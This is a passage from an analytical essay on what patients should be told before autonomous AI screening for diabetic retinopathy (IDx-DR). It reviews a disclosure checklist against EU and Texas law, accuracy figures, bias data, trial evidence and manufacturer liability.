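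The framework covers only tools with human oversight, on the grounds that autonomous AI is rare in health care. So neither it nor Hatherley directly answers the claim that Ursin and colleagues make. The framework's two criteria are still easy to apply to IDx-DR, and both favour disclosure. A missed case can leave treatable disease unexamined for a year, which is a serious though infrequent harm, and a patient who learns that no doctor will look at the images can ask for a doctor to do so.

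Some recommendations do address autonomous tools. Kusterbeck, writing for Relias Media, quotes Rose, who co-wrote them and sees little difference between AI that informs clinicians and the decision support they already use. But when a tool makes decisions without a human, Rose thinks patients should know about it and give informed consent in advance.

### European law in late 2026

Ursin and colleagues write that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits fully automated decisions, but this is only partly correct. Article 22, as set out by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article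 22 GDPR)* explains that this right works as a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it. But there are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The conditions are stricter for health data, which include photographs of a patient's retina. A clinic can base an automated decision on these data only with the patient's explicit consent or when a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. A patient can give explicit consent only if they know the decision is automated, but a national screening programme might rely on legislation instead of consent.

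Article 22 also gives less than the "right to a second opinion" that Ursin and colleagues find in it. Patients who have consented to an automated decision can obtain human intervention from the organisation responsible, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't require the human to be a physician, nor does it require a new examination.

Article 13 supports item 1 better than Ursin and colleagues noticed. They cite it for the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The same provision also requires the organisation that collects the data to tell people that it uses automated decision-making and explain the significance and likely consequences. If Article 22 covers an examination with IDx-DR, a European clinic must disclose the automation whichever of that article's exceptions it relies on.

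Article 22 of the GDPR probably covers diagnosis by software, since after a negative result nobody will examine the patient's eyes for a year. This is an inference, because the leading rulings concern credit scores. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender or other company "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 might still apply if a clinic has a doctor sign the software's results without looking at the images.

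The 2025 ruling clarified how much explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

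Ursin and colleagues recommend a simple explanation of how IDx-DR reaches a diagnosis, which would come close to meeting this standard. A patient who asks why their own result was positive might be entitled to a more specific explanation, which the clinic would have to get from the manufacturer.

The EU's AI Act requires those who use certain high-risk systems to inform the people affected (Article 26(11)) and gives those people a right to an explanation (Article 86), but these rules don't normally apply to diagnostic software. They apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Diagnostic software is normally classed as high-risk instead because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

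*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that a further duty, in Article 50(1), has applied since 2 August 2026, but it concerns people who interact directly with an AI system. With IDx-DR, the camera operator uses the software, while the patient only looks into a camera. Italy has gone further than the EU as a whole, since Article 7 of its Law 132/2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

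*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that patients' rights law contains no explicit right against automated medical decisions at EU level, and does not clearly require health professionals to disclose the use of AI at every step of a medical decision.

### State law in the United States

American legislators have begun to impose the duty that Cohen could not find in case law, most clearly in Texas. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since 1 September 2025, requires health care practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to disclose this to patients. Civil penalties run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a deliberate one. A second Texas law, HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to tell patients or their representatives about AI systems used in diagnosis or treatment, as Holland & Knight (2025) explain. A Texas clinic that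 uses IDx-DR must therefore tell its patients about the AI.

SB 1188 also allows diagnostic AI only if the practitioner reviews "all records created with artificial intelligence" to the standards of the state medical board. The legislators seem to have had decision support in mind. If the software's report is such a record, a clinician has to review it. The statute doesn't make clear whether reading the one-line result is enough or whether someone must also look at the photographs, which would end autonomous screening in Texas.

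The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* points out that SB 1188 also does not specify how practitioners should make the disclosure. A clinic could probably comply with a notice that it uses AI in diagnosis, but a patient who read that notice could still believe that a doctor would check the photographs.

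## Can doctors deliver what the checklist asks, and does it help patients?

A doctor can tell a patient in one sentence that software will make the diagnosis, but explaining the other seven items takes longer and requires knowing the product. In a November 2021 commentary, Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava answer some of the questions a doctor would have. Michael Abràmoff founded the manufacturer and was its executive chairman, and Chris Tava held shares in it. Abràmoff is also the first author of the 2018 trial, so much of the evidence comes from the same source as the commentary.

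### Explaining how the software works

Ursin and colleagues treat IDx-DR as a black box, but the commentary describes it as "biomarker based" and "explicitly not a black box system". Biomarkers here are visible signs of disease, such as haemorrhages.

The published design supports each side in part. Because the software has a separate detector for each kind of lesion, a doctor can truthfully say that it looks for the same signs as an eye specialist. The design also helps researchers explain the software's mistakes. In the 2018 trial, the software gave fewer false alarms in people over 65. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that a membrane on the surface of the retina reflects more light in younger people, and that the software can mistake these reflections for fatty deposits.

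It's hard to say why a neural network classified a particular spot as a haemorrhage, and the source code is private. The clinic receives only the final result. An engineer at the company can understand part of how the system works, but it is a black box to a patient who asks why their result was positive. The company could improve this by returning the photographs with the detected lesions marked.

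### False results and missing results

Ursin and colleagues suggest that doctors give patients the software's sensitivity and specificity. A patient who has received a result is more likely to want to know the chance that it is right, which also depends on how common the disease is. The table applies the trial's headline figures to 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have more than mild disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
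|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the patient | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Software clears the patient | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only about half of the positive results are correct, compared with more than 98% of the negative ones. In the trial, where nearly a quarter of participants had the disease, 73% of positive results were correct. Hanhart and colleagues estimate that 10–15% of people screened usually have the disease and report that 12–51% of positive results are then correct, so the example is near the top of their range.

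Ursin and colleagues also describe the risk of error as the "ratio of false-positive to false-negative results". A patient would learn very little from this ratio, which is about six to one in the table, because it would stay the same if the software made twice as many mistakes of both kinds.

A missed case is more serious than a false alarm, though most of the disease the software missed in the trial was not yet sight-threatening. It missed one of the 38 participants whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and four of 51 when the researchers also counted macular swelling visible on the cross-sectional scan.

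The checklist doesn't mention that the software may give no result. Hanhart and colleagues report that 12–43% of images are unusable when clinics use cameras that don't require widened pupils. Ten of the 33 trial participants whose images failed the software's quality check had more than mild disease, so a clinic can't treat a failed test as a negative one. Patients should know before the test that they may still need to see a specialist.

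Kiener illustrates the original meaning of "mismatch" with a program that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma. The rating was accurate for asthmatics who received the intensive treatment they normally get, but dangerous for any who didn't. For IDx-DR, the nearest equivalent is a patient outside the group the FDA authorised it for, such as someone who has had laser treatment. The eligibility questions staff ask before the test protect such a patient better than a warning about mismatch would.

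### Bias

Kiener warns that programs can be biased because their training data include too few people from some groups, or because they learn from doctors' prejudiced decisions. He thinks patients should be told about this, even though nobody expects doctors to warn them about their own biases. People tend to assume that machines are free of human prejudice, and they would keep that false belief if doctors said nothing. He adds that patients who consent to a procedure accept its inherent risks, whereas they could hold a doctor responsible for the doctor's own bias.

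Hatherley calls this a double standard. He replies that people often distrust algorithms more than human judgement, and that existing safeguards do little to control doctors' biases. He also argues that clinical teams keep decision-support software in check.

No clinical team checks IDx-DR's results, so Hatherley can't rely on that safeguard. Kiener's point about responsibility is also weaker here, because the manufacturer accepts liability. His point about false belief still holds, but how strong a warning patients need depends on how biased the software is.

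Ursin and colleagues cite the diversity of the 819 trial participants, but they mistake those participants for the people whose images the developers used to train the software. The trial paper gives no racial breakdown of the training group. For a patient, though, a diverse test group is better evidence than a diverse training set, because it shows how the finished software performs.

The software's specificity was significantly higher in people over 65, but the researchers found no significant effect of sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar control or clouding of the lens on its sensitivity or specificity. However, the analysis included only 231 Black participants. If the disease was as common among them as among the other participants, about 56 had it, and an estimate of sensitivity from so few people could be wrong by about nine percentage points in either direction.

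More worryingly, 34 of 265 Black participants (13%) had no result that the researchers could analyse, compared with 34 of 557 white participants (6%). A simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else gives a difference that would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times, although Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference between the people they could analyse and those they couldn't. The software may not be the cause, since the reading centre's own grading was incomplete in 40 of the 73 unanalysed cases. A clinic should still check whether its tests fail more often for some groups.

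Abràmoff and colleagues argue that lesion detectors carry less risk of racial bias because haemorrhages and other signs of retinopathy are the same in all ethnic groups. This is a good reason to expect similar accuracy across groups when the photographs are clear, but some groups may be harder to photograph clearly.

The newer evidence comes from the handheld-camera version that Abràmoff and colleagues tested in 2024. Nearly half of the participants were Hispanic and 17% were Black. The researchers found no significant differences by race, ethnicity or sex, although the difference in specificity between men and women was close to significant (p = 0.057). The camera was a clearer problem. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, mainly because the lesions lay outside the photographed area. Expert readers given the same pictures missed all 14 and nine more. According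 to the researchers, none of the 14 eyes needed immediate treatment. A doctor should therefore quote the accuracy figures for the clinic's own camera.

Researchers who compared four commercial AI systems in Tanzania in 2026 found meaningful differences in accuracy, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*.

### Cyber-attack

Kiener is mainly concerned with "input attacks", in which someone makes a change to a medical image that no person would notice but that causes the program to give the wrong answer. Several American courts have held that doctors need to disclose only risks "inherent" in a procedure, and the risk of a crime by an outsider seems not to be inherent. Kiener replies that an input attack exploits the way the program normally works and doesn't require breaking into it, so he considers the risk inseparable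 from the procedure.

Hatherley thinks the danger is exaggerated. He argues that the main threat from such attacks is insurance fraud, which costs insurers and hospitals money but doesn't seriously endanger patients. He also says that even simple detectors can identify the altered images very reliably, and that nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, although it has harmed patients by shutting down operating theatres.

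Hatherley has the better argument here. Even Kiener finds the case for disclosure strongest when a patient's health depends critically on AI, as in surgery. Someone who tampered with a retinal photograph could delay a diagnosis, but would have little reason to. A doctor short of time could leave this item out. A leak of patients' photographs is a more ordinary danger, and the doctor can mention it when explaining how the company handles data.

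### A second opinion and the patient's data

Ursin and colleagues concede that direct referrals reduce the benefit of the software. In the example above, specialists see 171 of the 1,000 patients. If 100 patients chose a specialist from the start, that number would rise to about 254, an increase of nearly half. Patients who decline the software also risk having no examination at all, since many patients already miss the yearly one. A clinic that offers direct referral should book the appointment before the patient leaves.

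A human second opinion isn't always better than the software's result. In the 2024 study, expert readers using the handheld camera's photographs found disease in 67.2% of affected eyes, while the software found it in 79.6%. The readers almost never gave a false alarm, though. Asking a person to reread the photographs would therefore be a good way to correct false positives but a poor way to find missed disease, so a patient who doubts a negative result needs a full eye examination.

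Ursin and colleagues point out that some patients may fear becoming research subjects during a routine examination. A program that kept learning from its patients would blur the line between care and research. IDx-DR is locked, so a patient's photographs don't change the program while clinics are using it. This should reassure patients, but the manufacturer could still keep the photographs to develop its next version, and the doctor has to check the contract to find out whether it does.

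Crew, Reidy and colleagues (2024), in *A Narrative Review of Ethical Issues in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed nine papers, including the one by Ursin and colleagues. They warn that a data leak could expose patients to discrimination by insurers or employers. They also ask whether patients should share in the profits from software trained on their data, but none of the papers described a company that had agreed to this.

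### Liability and other eye diseases

Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava object to calling IDx-DR "AI-aided" diagnosis. They present the company's liability as a consequence of the system's full autonomy. The checklist omits this liability. Hanhart and colleagues call the arrangement exceptional because most sellers of medical AI disclaim liability and leave it with physicians. The arrangement is contractual and presumably doesn't cover a clinic's own mistakes, such as testing someone who isn't eligible or failing to send a referral. A patient mainly needs to know whom to contact if something goes wrong.

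The checklist also omits the fact that the software tests for only one disease. The software cleared the six trial participants with enlarged optic cups, and 13 of the 26 who had deposits or tissue changes that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues reply that little evidence supports screening for these other diseases, and they estimate that only about two of the 819 participants would have had glaucoma that went unreferred. That is a fair defence of the test's design, but patients still need to know about the limit, because someone who thinks their eyes are healthy may skip an ordinary eye examination.

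### Does AI screening help patients?

The strongest recent evidence comes from a randomised trial of 2,378 people in Tanzania. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced the results on 13 October 2026 in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care*. Among people whose disease needed a referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard screening group. Those who attended went after an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*.

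The trial didn't test whether telling patients about AI helps them. Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* that all participants agreed in advance to either kind of screening and staff used the same counselling script for both groups. The AI group heard their results immediately and in person, while the others heard by telephone some weeks later, after a doctor had graded the photographs. Speed and personal contact could explain much of the gain. The trial also used a different system, SELENA+, and was too small to show whether AI screening saves sight.

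A Rwandan trial, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, comes closer to isolating the effect of an immediate result. The software had flagged all 275 participants for referral. Researchers randomly assigned them to hear this at once or to wait for advice until a human had graded their photographs. Of those told at once, 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of the others. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

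Hanhart and colleagues report that the ACCESS trial (2024) also found better follow-up among young people with diabetes after autonomous screening than after an ordinary referral. All three trials compared ways of screening people or giving them results, and none compared fuller with briefer disclosure about AI. The trials support offering the test, but they aren't evidence that the checklist improves health or that disclosure would put patients off.

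### What to say in a short appointment

Some of the most useful information for patients is about the disease and how to get treatment, rather than about AI. Before the Tanzanian trial, researchers interviewed 300 patients from the local screening programme. Those who understood that retinopathy is treatable, and those who knew where the referral hospital was, were more likely to attend follow-up. Cleland and colleagues also held two focus groups to ask people with diabetes what they would want to hear with their result. The planned counselling covered what retinopathy is, how it can damage sight, how referral works and the fact that safe, effective treatments exist. Ursin and colleagues intend their eight items to supplement such basic information, but a doctor with two minutes could easily spend them on the items and leave out the basics.

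Patients in the English survey and the American focus groups also wanted to know how accurate the software is and what happens to their data, so even a short conversation should cover both. Much less is known about patients in Africa. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, find no systematic study of how patients in sub-Saharan Africa understand autonomous diagnostic AI. They propose telling patients when such a system is involved and letting them ask for human review. The Tanzanian results suggest that clinics should offer this review without delaying the software's result, since patients who had to wait for a human grader were less likely to reach a specialist.

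Doctors can give patients some of the detail in writing. The manufacturer's AI facts label would work for this, but the company supplies it along with the result, which is too late for consent. A clinic would need to give patients the same information before taking the photographs.

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a form of layered consent, a short conversation with optional further detail. Clinics would also offer human-only review without penalty and check the patient's understanding with three questions. They would aim for at least 80% comprehension and a median trust rating of at least four out of five. The paper doesn't test the scheme on patients. The comprehension target is sensible, but the trust target could encourage clinics to reassure patients instead of informing them. A patient who understands that about half of positive results are false alarms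 might reasonably rate their trust in the software at three.
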